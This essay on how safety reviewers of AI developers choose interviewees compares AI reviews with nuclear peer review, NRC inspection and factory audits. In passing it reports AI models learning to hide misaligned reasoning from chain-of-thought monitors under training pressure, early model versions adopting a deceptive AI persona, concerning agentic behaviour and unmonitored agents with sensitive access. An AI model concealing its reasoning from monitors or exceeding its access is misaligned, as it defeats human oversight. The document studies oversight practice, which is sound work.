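A manager who sees only a score may not know about flaws in the test behind it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than the published result. METR became slightly less worried about the ability these experiments tested, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. The staff who ran the experiments would be the natural people to ask what went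 wrong and whether the problems affected anything else.

A reviewer may look for the person who set a cut-off and find that nobody set one. METR noted in the same review that Anthropic had not given even a rough idea of how often a model would have to misbehave before this suggested dangerous goals. When there is no cut-off, the person to interview is whoever judged the results acceptable.

Time pressure is easier to trace when a process has a fixed length. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting staff use new models more widely as agents. Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, during internal use. The people who carried out the review can explain what they would have tested with another week, while an executive may know only that the model passed.

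The people who run a test may not know what happened in it. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident in the company's cybersecurity tests occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Engineers interviewed in June could have said in good faith that the tests had gone normally. A reviewer would have learned more by asking to meet whoever had read the transcripts, even if the answer was that nobody had.

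Evaluation staff are hardest to reach just before a release, when a reviewer most wants to see them. The few people who are good at bringing out a model's abilities may also move straight from one model to the next.

### Post-training

Much post-training consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and software scores the attempts. A manager can explain what the scoring should reward, but it can unintentionally reward something else, and the people who wrote the scoring code are more likely to know what it does reward.

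If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to produce reasoning that looks harmless while it continues to misbehave. Anyone who monitors the reasoning then gets less warning. In its 2025 review, METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm that it had neither directly trained the model to make its reasoning acceptable to people nor penalised it for reasoning about deception and reward hacking.

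Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details on this and four other subjects, Anthropic found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its risk report. In the final version, it acknowledged that training had applied some pressure, which probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It attributed the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only in response to METR's questions. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, but it had moved away from it in newer models, and it credited METR with speeding up some of the changes.

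The correction affected METR's assessment. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, especially under this kind of pressure, and rated this a significant issue. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low.

The correction came from a follow-up request, not an interview, so it doesn't show that interviews catch such errors. But a reviewer who had traced this checklist item to the people who designed the rewards might have found the mistake sooner, if at least one of them knew all the relevant facts.

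In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to scoring code in about 8% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists this alongside the 2025 case and a much smaller error in Opus 4.6. The essay speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel, and that nobody was directly responsible for making sure all of them avoided the mistake.

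If that guess is right, a designer of coding environments could have told a reviewer that the scoring code never received the reasoning, and been right about her own work. The reviewer would need to interview people from several groups and whoever approves environments for the main training run. If nobody has that job, that would be an important finding.

Checking records would have been a better way than interviews to find the error. Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring code received would probably have revealed the error that affected 8% of samples. An inspector who knew what to look for would have had about a 0.02% chance of missing it (0.92^100). The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so 100 samples would have had at most about a 1% chance of including it. Interviews are more useful for finding out why nobody was checking.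 The problem recurred. Webull reports that Anthropic later estimated that reasoning had leaked into the scoring in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A safety reviewer may also want to interview staff who did work by hand because an automated check failed. Anthropic scanned its environments for Opus 4.6 to find any that might encourage a model to seek power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic review of the unscanned environments, and whoever did that could tell the safety reviewer how closely they looked.

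People who used early versions of a model may have seen behavior that users of the final version never will. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, the earliest versions of Opus 4 often played characters with undesirable goals. One took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts of that research were in its training data. Anthropic found that this happened only in rare contexts and added measures that largely eliminated it.

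Employees who have seen a model behave surprisingly may work anywhere in the company. Anthropic's employees report such behaviour through a feedback button and an internal Slack channel, so a reviewer could ask for the reports filed before a release and interview some of the employees who filed them. IST notes that nearly all of the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally, so its managers could not have told a reviewer about the risk at the time.

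Post-training staff are hard to reach because they know things competitors would like to learn. In its 2025 report, Anthropic redacted details of how it filters data, how it trains models and how its models differ across generations. A reviewer may have more success asking to meet the designers about one narrow point, such as whether the scoring code had access to the model's reasoning, than asking for a general discussion of training.

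### Security

Security policies describe the protections a developer intends to have, but the people who run the systems know more about where those protections are missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not cover these contractor chats for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. An executive who had read only the policy could have told a reviewer that the filters were in place. The better person to interview would have been whoever set up the contractors' access.

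Some gaps never produce a ticket or an approval request. In March 2026 METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. An incident handler who works from alerts would have known little about the other 90%. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Nobody approves an accidental exception, so the reviewer should also talk to engineers who run agents every day.

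The people who grant employees access may also have to decide what AI agents can access. secureainow writes that agents inside AI companies often have permissions similar to those of human staff. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. If an infrastructure engineer set up an agent's permissions without involving the security team, a reviewer who interviewed only security staff would miss the person who knows most about them.

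Security staff have good reasons to be cautious about meeting outsiders. They know about weaknesses that an attacker could use, some of which may still be unfixed. They may also be on call, or in the middle of an investigation that lawyers want to keep confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing certain information on site with only part of the audit team, under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. One reviewer with security expertise could meet the incident handlers and tell the other reviewers only what they need to judge the claim.

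### Partial views and small teams

Frontline staff can describe their own work accurately and still mislead a reviewer about the whole system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that come from judging a whole system by one part of it. An evaluation engineer may have tested a model properly without knowing that post-training continued afterwards, and the post-training team may have assumed that someone would repeat the tests. To catch this kind of gap, the reviewer has to interview people on both sides of the handover, as hospital surveyors do.

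Finding interviewees through records also makes it easier for others to identify them. If three people designed the rewards for a set of tasks, and the published review quotes "a post-training engineer" on those rewards, their manager has a one in three chance of guessing who it was. Asking the developer for whoever wrote a particular code change is worse, because the request reveals who is being interviewed and why. The reviewer can instead ask to interview everyone who worked on that part of the system, or include that person in a longer list of names.

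If only one person could have known a fact, no wording will protect them. The reviewer should try to find the fact in a document and cite that instead. If no document contains it, the reviewer should ask the employee before using it, and may have to leave it out.

### Why senior staff still need interviews

Frontline staff often cannot explain why a problem was possible. Redwood Research thinks the 2025 case arose because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on the chain of thought. A reward designer could describe what her code did, but only senior staff could say whether the company had decided to accept the resulting pressure on the chain of thought or had never considered it. Senior staff also decide who is responsible for a check, how many people work on it, and whether a release goes ahead when the results are uncertain.

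Hospital surveyors still talk to managers, too. The Joint Commission's *Survey Activity Guide* (2013) includes a leadership session as well as tracers, and the official quoted by Relias Media describes talking to both staff and management along the patient's path.

Interviews with senior staff are most useful after the reviewer has spoken to frontline staff. For example, if an engineer has described tests he left out, the reviewer can find out whether the executive who approved the release knew they were missing. If she did not, the company has a problem with how information reaches her. If she did, she chose to accept the risk, and the safety case should explain why.

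## How nuclear peer reviewers and inspectors choose whom to see

A reviewer can use work records to find the people behind a claim. Nuclear reviewers also find people by watching a job in the plant and talking to whoever is doing it. Some are peers, experienced staff from other plants who visit for a few weeks by arrangement with the operator. Others are government inspectors, and in the United States some work at the plant all year.

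The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run nuclear plants, organises peer reviews worldwide. The reviews began as a voluntary pilot in 1991, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and WANO now requires its members to host them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates plants in the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, sends Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) to countries that ask for them. It had carried out 213 OSART missions by May 2022.

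### From the request to the final meeting

A plant's managers know about a peer review long before it happens. *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), WANO's guide for managers of new reactors, tells operators to request a review 18 to 24 months ahead, and a government needs to give the IAEA the same notice. According to the IAEA (2023), the leader of an OSART mission and a deputy visit the plant 12 to 18 months before the mission to agree its scope and explain the method. The leader then recruits up to 16 experts, each with at least ten years in the nuclear field and five in a supervisory position. The team includes nobody from the host country.

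At least a month before a review, the plant sends the team a package of documents about its organisation, working practices and safety performance. The package includes the plant's assessment of its own weaknesses, so reviewers arrive with some idea of where to look.

An OSART mission usually opens on a Tuesday with a meeting and a tour of the plant. From the next day, the experts start at eight, interviewing staff and watching them work. They write up their notes at four and meet from five to six to compare findings. In the last two days the team agrees on its conclusions, which it presents to the plant at an exit meeting. About four people return 12 to 18 months later to see what the plant has fixed.

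Reviewers compare notes daily, and this affects whom they meet. If one reviewer hears that a repair keeps being delayed and another notices operators working around the broken part, the team can look for the person who keeps postponing the repair. WANO schedules time for this kind of follow-up. In a typical two-week visit, reviewers examine each department in the first week, decide over the weekend which problems to investigate further, and do so in the second week.

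INPO's visits are similar in length. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, reported that 20 INPO evaluators spent two weeks at his members' plant following jobs from all the site's groups. They named five strengths and two areas for improvement. Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a different timetable that INPO tried. The full team spent a week at the plant and a week back in Atlanta reviewing material and starting its report, and a smaller team then returned to check the findings. METR got a similar benefit from its return visits to OpenAI.

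### Who decides which people reviewers meet

The plant assigns each reviewer a "counterpart" for the area under review, such as maintenance or chemistry. In WANO's guide, the counterpart is the area's most senior manager. The counterpart assembles the advance documents, discusses the interview and observation schedule with the reviewer by phone, and meets the reviewer every day of the visit. A preparation team at the plant works with the review's team leader to schedule the meetings, interviews and observations.

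The plant also provides a senior employee who joins the review team full time, attends its meetings and challenges its conclusions. Managers can therefore find out each day what worries the reviewers, and could guess whom the team will want to see next.

These arrangements help prevent mistakes, because the counterpart can tell a reviewer who has watched a job for an hour whether the crew always does it that way. But the counterpart is also the manager who will look bad if the reviewer finds a serious problem.

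The IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), which cover reviews of an operator's head office, give managers even more control. A reviewer who wants to interview a counterpart's subordinates or contractors should get the counterpart's permission the day before, which gives the counterpart an evening to prepare them. The interviewee's supervisor or the main contractor may also take part. The guidelines acknowledge that interviews are not anonymous and can make people cautious. They also tell reviewers to explain that the purpose is not to collect personal opinions or complaints, though a reviewer looking for dropped safety tests would want to hear such complaints.

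The rules make more sense for a review meant to help the host. The IAEA describes an OSART mission as a technical exchange rather than an inspection or audit. A plant manager who wants free advice from 16 experts has little reason to hide problems from them. An AI developer that wants a favourable public report has a much stronger reason to hide them, so a reviewer who copied the counterpart system would inherit its weaknesses without the shared purpose that makes them tolerable.

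Peer reviewers can still request more documents, choose which activities to watch and put the same question to several people. The IAEA advises, "Even if operator A told you the answer, ask operator B." A WANO team can stay longer or come back if it does not yet have an accurate picture.

### How watching work leads to other people

A reviewer begins by asking the plant what work it has planned during the visit, then chooses some of it to watch. The IAEA advises reviewers to watch the preparations too, including how workers collect their tools and parts. They should ask questions only when answering won't disrupt the work. Afterwards they should follow the paperwork, go over the job with supervisors and question the people who did it.

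For example, the maintenance manager, as the reviewer's counterpart, might tell the reviewer when and where a pump will be repaired. At the pump, the reviewer meets a mechanic and perhaps a radiation technician. The paperwork names the operator who isolated the pump and the planner who allowed three hours for the work. These people are involved because the repair needed them, not because the manager nominated them for an interview.

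A manager who expects reviewers can still put the best mechanic on the job. Doing this for every job is much harder, because a plant runs day and night and needs qualified people on each shift. The manager would also have to guess which jobs the reviewers will choose.

Watching the work also makes some questions easier to answer. An engineer may hesitate to volunteer that her team skips a check, since that means reporting her colleagues. If the reviewer has just seen them skip it, she only has to explain why.

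A reviewer who drops in at random moments will mostly see long jobs. Suppose a team's 40-hour week consists of four eight-hour jobs and 48 ten-minute checks. The long jobs fill 32 of the 40 hours, so the reviewer has an 80% chance of arriving during one, although they make up only 8% of the jobs. If the short checks matter most for safety, the reviewer should draw some of them from the work log and arrange to be there when they next take place. For long jobs, the IAEA advises watching for several half-hours spread through the day, which can reveal more than a single three-hour visit.

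### What a plant can do with 18 months' notice

The WANO guide explains in detail how a plant should prepare for a review. About 18 months beforehand, the plant forms a preparation team, which has each department assess itself against the standards the reviewers will use. Managers question each counterpart at "readiness review boards", and the plant studies what reviewers found at other new reactors. Its staff can also join reviews elsewhere to learn how the process works. The guide says the desired outcome is a review with no safety-significant findings.

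Much of this preparation is good for safety. If a plant finds and repairs a fault in its fire protection because reviewers are coming, the review has already helped. But a reviewer who then reports that fire protection is sound has seen the plant only after 18 months of preparation, and its ordinary standard may be lower.

Preparation can become staged access, where reviewers meet prepared people and see prepared work instead of normal operations. The IAEA makes staging easier by advising reviewers to plan, agree and announce most observations in advance, but it also expects the host to keep to its normal work schedule so that the team sees typical activities. A reviewer could check the schedule by asking for the work plan as it stood a month before the visit and comparing it with the work actually done. If the plant postponed difficult jobs until after the reviewers left, the people assigned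 to those jobs would be good people to interview.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, so they don't need to arrange visits. Under 10 CFR 50.70, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an operator must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The inspectors must still identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety.

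A further clause requires the operator of a power reactor to ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site, unless the inspector asks them to. The clause was still in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*, in the version dated January 2025.

The rule stops staff from passing on where an inspector is at a given moment. Otherwise, a guard who saw an inspector come through the gate could phone the control room, and the operators could open the right procedure and turn off the radio before she got there. Such warnings would let a plant prepare for an unannounced visit in ten minutes. The rule does not try to hide that inspectors work at the site, which everyone knows.

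An escort can give the same warning. In older guidance, the NRC quotes an argument that a minor delay in getting an inspector onto a site was compatible with the access rule. It also quotes an offer to have an escort ready without delay if the NRC announced the inspection in advance. An inspector could thus have avoided the delay only by giving up surprise. After the NRC's regional offices raised concerns, its lawyers stressed that inspectors' access had to be equivalent to that of regular employees, so an inspector can walk to the turbine hall alone if an employee can.

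The access rule drew objections that AI developers might also raise. One concerned proprietary information, and the NRC replied that the law requires federal employees to keep such information confidential. Another was that the access amounted to an unconstitutional warrantless search. The NRC replied that holders of a licence or construction permit have consented in advance to lawful inspections.

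Free movement around a plant doesn't give an inspector a representative sample of its staff. When a plant has had serious performance problems, the NRC can send a separate team to assess its safety culture, the shared values and habits that put safety ahead of other goals. The NRC's procedure for this, issued in April 2025, is the closest nuclear precedent for the sample plan for 400 people. The team gets a current organisation chart with names and contact details, then chooses focus-group members at random from each functional area, such as operations or engineering. All staff receive a message explaining the assessment and how to contact the team if they want to talk.

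If a department is too small for two focus groups, the team can combine it with another or interview people individually. The team can interview control-room operators and security officers one or two at a time while they are on shift, since they cannot all leave their posts together. At least two assessors independently collect information from each group, and the team can add interviewees if the results conflict.

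| Review | Notice the plant gets | Who chooses or arranges the interviews | How reviewers reach people the plant did not nominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANO review of a new reactor | The operator requests it 18–24 months ahead | The plant schedules them with the team leader; reviewers can ask for more information | Watching work, staying longer or returning |
| IAEA review of a head office | The host requests it 18–24 months ahead | Reviewers, with the counterpart's permission for subordinates and contractors | Watching meetings and visiting plants |
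| NRC resident inspectors | Staff know that inspectors work on site but must not announce their presence | The inspector | Going to the work area unannounced |
| NRC safety culture assessment | A message to staff beforehand | The NRC, which picks focus-group members at random | Random selection and an open invitation |

### Problems that reviewers missed

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had corroded a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. The leak had gone on for years while NRC resident inspectors worked at the site.

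The inspectors, unlike peer reviewers, were free to approach anyone, but that freedom is of little use if nobody notices which employees have become worth approaching. One sign to follow up was that rust particles kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors in the reactor building, so staff had to change them unusually often. An inspector could have asked the people who changed the filters how long this had been going on, and then asked the engineers where they thought the rust came from. An NRC task force later concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

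Outsiders rarely see peer reviewers' reports, so they find it harder to judge how the reviewers performed before such events. WANO keeps the results of its reviews on a website for members. The IAEA is more open, at least about its head-office reviews. It lifts restrictions on a report 90 days after submitting it, unless the country concerned objects.

In August 2002, the Japanese government revealed that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants as far back as the 1980s, in some cases to hide cracks. The government had learned of this from an engineer who wrote to the authorities in 2000 and had inspected TEPCO's reactors for a contractor, General Electric. Reviewers who relied on TEPCO's records would have read the false versions, and an interview list limited to TEPCO employees would have left out the engineer. He also belonged to a group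 that IAEA head-office reviewers can now interview only with the counterpart's permission.

In 2006, largely because of Davis-Besse, the NRC added safety culture to its regular oversight of plants, which includes its procedure for choosing focus-group members at random. In response to the Japanese case, TEPCO's president resigned and the company had to shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

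WANO made its largest changes after the 2011 accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems and three reactors melted down. It moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also reviews companies' head offices to see how decisions there affect safety at the plants. By 2018, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), these corporate reviews were compulsory every six years, and WANO had added an overall assessment to each plant review. WANO now monitors plants' performance between reviews and gives more help to those that need it.

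Reviewing every four years instead of every six gives problems less time to grow unnoticed, and corporate reviews include the executives who set budgets and deadlines. But neither change gives reviewers more control over which frontline staff they meet. If managers steer them away from the same people every time, reviewers will still miss those people, even with more frequent visits.

### What carries over to an AI developer

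Peer reviewers can recognise shortcuts because they have done the same work. An engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests at OpenAI could judge how hard Anthropic's testers had tried, but Anthropic has good reason to exclude her, because AI developers compete on the methods she would need to see. Nuclear operators usually lose little by showing another plant how they maintain a pump. Former employees with no remaining financial ties, academics and non-profit evaluators are more realistic choices, but there are few of them, so it would be hard to follow the IAEA's practice of using different experts for every mission.

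A reviewer can also watch work at an AI developer, though less of it is visible. A reviewer who walks through the office sees people at screens and cannot tell who is running a safety test. The reviewer could instead choose a test from the schedule and sit with whoever sets it up, decides when to stop it, reads the transcripts and writes the summary. The test may run overnight with nobody there, and AI agents may do much of the routine work, so the parts worth attending are those where a person makes a decision.

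Meetings are easier to observe. The IAEA suggests noting whether everyone at a meeting can raise safety concerns, who contributes to the discussion, and what comes up that was not on the agenda. At a meeting about whether to release a model, the reviewer might see an engineer begin an objection and drop it when the discussion moves on. The engineer would be an obvious person to interview afterwards, and the reviewer would have found her without relying on a list from the developer.

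A reviewer at a nuclear plant can see from the shift rota who will be in the control room at three in the morning. Most staff at AI developers have no such rota, so a reviewer there can't predict what mix of people will be working together. The exceptions are security teams with on-call rotas and the last days of testing before a release. A reviewer would see more of the work in three short visits during those last days than in a full week a month later, when the engineers have moved on to the next model. Developers will resist visits at such a busy time, but being observed takes up less of an engineer's day than being interviewed.

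AI developers have no resident inspectors with the NRC's legal right of entry. The METR team in Anthropic's offices comes closest, and Anthropic's phrase "employee-like access" resembles the wording of the nuclear rule. But METR's access depends on an agreement with the company, while an NRC inspector's comes from a federal regulation. The NRC also supplies its inspectors' communication equipment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, whereas the METR team uses Anthropic's. A company could in principle see whom a reviewer messages on its systems, so reviewers should have a separate way to contact staff.

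An agreement with a developer could copy the no-announcement clause almost word for word, and an honest developer would lose very little by accepting it. Staff would know that reviewers were in the building and could read certain channels, which is only fair. But nobody would warn a team that a reviewer was on the way, post on Slack that one had joined a meeting, or tell a manager whom the reviewer had spoken to.

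The NRC's use of two assessors for each group could also help a resident team that relies too much on the employees it knows best. A second reviewer who does not work in the office could choose some interviewees from the staff list and talk to them without first hearing the resident team's opinion of them.

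## Prepared interviews in factory audits and what exposes them

Brands and retailers use "social audits" to check pay, working hours, safety and treatment of workers at their suppliers. An auditor typically has a few days on site, and either the buyer or the supplier pays. A clothing factory can lose its biggest customer over a bad audit, whereas a nuclear plant usually loses little by showing its weaknesses to a peer reviewer. The factory's managers therefore have a strong reason to control which workers the auditor meets.

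Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, 23 people from clothing suppliers and brands, and 46 garment workers. *Hidden Harm* (2021), by Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains, covers nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Transparentem's investigators met workers away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge. Workers at most of the sites described attempts to deceive auditors, which several of the companies denied. The investigators did not ask every worker about audits, so the interviews cannot show what share of workers saw deception.

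### How managers control what auditors hear

The simplest way for a factory to prepare interviews is to coach workers on what to say about their hours, wages or age. A former representative of a European brand told Human Rights Watch that workers interviewed on site often all gave the same answers. In a 2018 survey cited by Transparentem, 40% of 203 auditors from 16 countries said they had met workers who seemed to be repeating coached answers. Some factories hire consultants who train workers and managers for the audit and help produce false records.

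Managers also steer auditors towards favoured workers and away from the most vulnerable or aggrieved, as a developer could by choosing which employees a reviewer interviews. If the favoured workers are content, managers don't need to coach them.

Managers keep other workers away from auditors. At almost every site Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said that adolescents had to hide or stay away during audits. AsiaGlobal Online lists dormitories, bathrooms, a warehouse and a factory cellar among the hiding places. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*, workers at all three factories in one investigation said managers hid people or sent them home, and workers at two said managers told them to lie. Some consultants take auditors to a "show factory" instead of the one they meant to inspect, or invent records for whole teams of nonexistent workers.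 Auditors who choose interviewees at random will still miss anyone whom managers have taken off the list or out of the building.

The threat of reprisals can keep the remaining workers quiet. Human Rights Watch's *Social Audit Reforms and Labor Rights Ruse* (2020) calls workplace interviews a major problem because managers and colleagues can see who is talking to the auditor. Workers also worry about harming each other by speaking up, which a private room would not change. One woman who was experiencing sexual harassment told Human Rights Watch that some workers were brave enough to tell the truth, but "we don't want our courage to ruin other workers' lives" if the factory lost its orders.

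Kelly, Miedema and colleagues (2019), in *Fig Leaf for Fashion*, a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign, argue that social auditing protects brands and fails workers. Campaigners look for failures, so the factories they describe are probably worse than average. But auditors who spoke to Human Rights Watch, many with more than a decade of experience, described the same tricks.

### What SMETA and SA8000 require

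Two sets of audit rules, SMETA and SA8000, are meant to keep managers from choosing who is interviewed. SMETA is an audit method run by Sedex, a membership organisation whose suppliers can share one audit with many customers. SA8000 is a certification standard that belongs to Social Accountability International.

Under Sedex's *Minimum Requirements* (2026), only the auditor may choose which workers to interview, and should do so just before the interview to leave little time for coaching. The auditor picks some names from a list of workers on site and others while walking around the factory on a route the auditor sets. Sedex suggests including night-shift workers, people in hazardous jobs, anyone who has recently taken leave and anyone with a disciplinary record. The auditor must also check the files of some workers who are not on site that day, which could reveal people whom managers sent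 home.

The number of interviews rises with the number of workers. These are the figures in force since April 2026 for a standard audit:

| Workers on site | Auditor days | Individual interviews | Group interviews | Total workers interviewed | Interview time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–100 | 1 | 5 | 1 group of 5 | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 101–500 | 2 | 6 | 4 groups of 5 | 26 | 6 hours |
| 501–1,000 | 3 | 12 | 6 groups of 5 | 42 | 8.5 hours |
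| 1,001–2,000 | 4 | 20 | 8 groups of 4 | 52 | 12.5 hours |
| 2,001 or more | 4 | 22 | 8 groups of 5 | at least 62 | 14 hours |

The totals are compulsory, but auditors can change the split between individual and group interviews if they record the reason. Sedex recommends interviewing more workers at larger sites, up to 135 at sites with 15,001 to 20,000 people.

A site with 400 workers needs 26 interviewees, close to the 25 in the sample plan for an AI developer. Sedex recommends interviewing only six of the 26 alone, for as little as 15 minutes each, and the rest in groups. Groups let an auditor hear from many people quickly, and some workers talk more freely among colleagues. Others follow the majority, which is why Sedex limits groups to five. An AI reviewer could use a group to learn how a test normally runs, but an engineer who thinks the team dropped an important test should have the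 chance to say so alone.

The SA8000 rules put more weight on individual interviews. *SAAS Procedure 200* (Scott, 2020) sets the number at ten for a site with 251 to 500 employees. Auditors must tell the company that they will select workers at random, and they keep a list of interviewees that managers may not see. They use the list to choose different people at the next audit or to return to someone. If other evidence does not support what workers said, the auditors must arrange off-site interviews, a special audit or both. A safety reviewer at an AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that a single unsupported complaint leads to more interviews rather than a note in the report that nobody could confirm it.

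Off-site interviews are optional under SMETA, but SA8000 requires auditors in the highest-risk countries to interview two to ten workers away from the factory.

In a semi-announced audit, the company knows roughly when auditors will come but not the exact day. It used to receive the audit plan with the announcement. From June 2026, under the *SAI Procedure 200 Supplement* (Scott and Brookes, 2026), it gets the plan only at the opening meeting, so managers have less time to work out which departments to prepare.

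SAAS (2022), the body that accredits SA8000 auditing firms, warned that many of them were interviewing too few workers. When SAAS made surveillance audits annual, it roughly doubled the length of each one but left the old sample sizes in its tables, and many firms did not double the samples as required. A reviewer's contract should therefore state the number of interviews for each visit, since a longer visit does not automatically include more.

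### What different kinds of audit find

The largest gap in the published figures is between audits and anonymous surveys. ELEVATE, an auditing firm, runs both. In its survey in Bangladesh, 30% of workers said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment, while its audits there over the same period reported inhumane treatment, a broader category, in 0.18% of cases. In India, 28% of surveyed workers reported experiencing sexual harassment, and 0.8% of audits found inhumane treatment. The survey percentages count workers and the audit percentages count findings, so their ratio is meaningless. But one victim in a factory should be enough for a finding, so the audit figures should be higher than the survey figures. Since they are far lower, the audits clearly miss most of the problem.

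Human Rights Watch analysed 50 audit reports from six large firms. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How to fight sexual harassment at work*, the reports covered sexual harassment briefly at best, and some left it out. A likely reason is that the auditors held all their worker interviews on site. The analysis had no audits of the same factories with off-site interviews for comparison, so it cannot show how much the location alone matters.

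Case comparisons support the same conclusion. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* compares auditors' findings with those of independent investigations, many of them by the Worker Rights Consortium, which interviews workers off site and takes no money from suppliers or brands. The findings differ sharply, but all the cases come from factories that had already been investigated, so they cannot show how often audits fail. The investigations also took more time. One auditing expert told Human Rights Watch about an inquiry that found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers through off-site interviews and dormitory visits, but it used 100 staff days, which must account for some of its success.

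Only 10% of the 250 fashion brands in a 2020 index reported that their audits included interviews away from the factory.

There is less good evidence on surprise visits. SAAS wants companies to have as little notice as possible so that they cannot change their normal practices, and auditors told Human Rights Watch that notice makes coaching and false records more likely. This is plausible, but buyers may send surprise audits to the factories they already distrust, so these audits could find more violations even if surprise made no difference. *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020) found that suppliers improved more when audits were announced in advance, perhaps because notice made the audit feel more cooperative. That is a good reason to announce a visit meant to help a factory improve, but notice is riskier when a reviewer wants to know whether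 a safety claim was true last month.

Audit results also vary with the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), an earlier study by the same three researchers, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, when it was all male, and, as Human Rights Watch also notes, when the supplier paid for the audit. Auditors were not assigned to factories at random, so some of these factories may really have had fewer violations. Still, the result for returning auditors suggests that reviewers who go back to the same developer each year may report fewer problems. SA8000 limits how long one person can lead a company's audits, and a developer's reviewers could rotate in the same way.

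### When stricter audits lead to better hiding

Auditing harder can backfire on a buyer who suspects deception. Plambeck and Taylor (2016) showed this with a mathematical model in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*. A supplier can avoid failing an audit either by preventing harm or by hiding it, and the better it hides harm, the less it gains from preventing it.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a supplier prevents a problem with probability *c* and, if there is one, hides it with probability *h*. An audit finds an unhidden problem with probability *a*, and being caught costs the supplier 1. Its expected penalty is

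*a* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *h*)

Each additional unit of care, *c*, reduces the penalty by *a*(1 − *h*), and this reduction shrinks as hiding, *h*, improves. Suppose also that care costs the supplier *c*² and hiding costs *h*²/2, so hiding is cheaper. The table shows what the supplier does to minimize its total cost.

| | Weaker audit (*a* = 0.5) | Stricter audit (*a* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing the problem (*c*) | 14% | 12% |
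| Chance of hiding it (*h*) | 43% | 71% |
| Chance that there is a problem | 86% | 88% |
| Chance that the audit finds one | 24% | 21% |

The stricter audit makes problems slightly more common and finds fewer of them. This result depends on the supplier's costs, and if hiding problems were expensive, the supplier would respond by taking more care. Plambeck and Taylor found that stricter audits backfire when the supplier is likely to succeed in hiding problems. Even penalties for deceiving auditors can then be counterproductive.

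Under this model, a reviewer of AI developers would probably learn little from more interviews if the developer can easily prepare everyone interviewed. The reviewer should first make preparation harder by choosing interviewees late and from a complete list, and only then ask for more interviews.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each industrial plant there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution.

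The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules. Each of these plants had an auditor who was assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the auditor's measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

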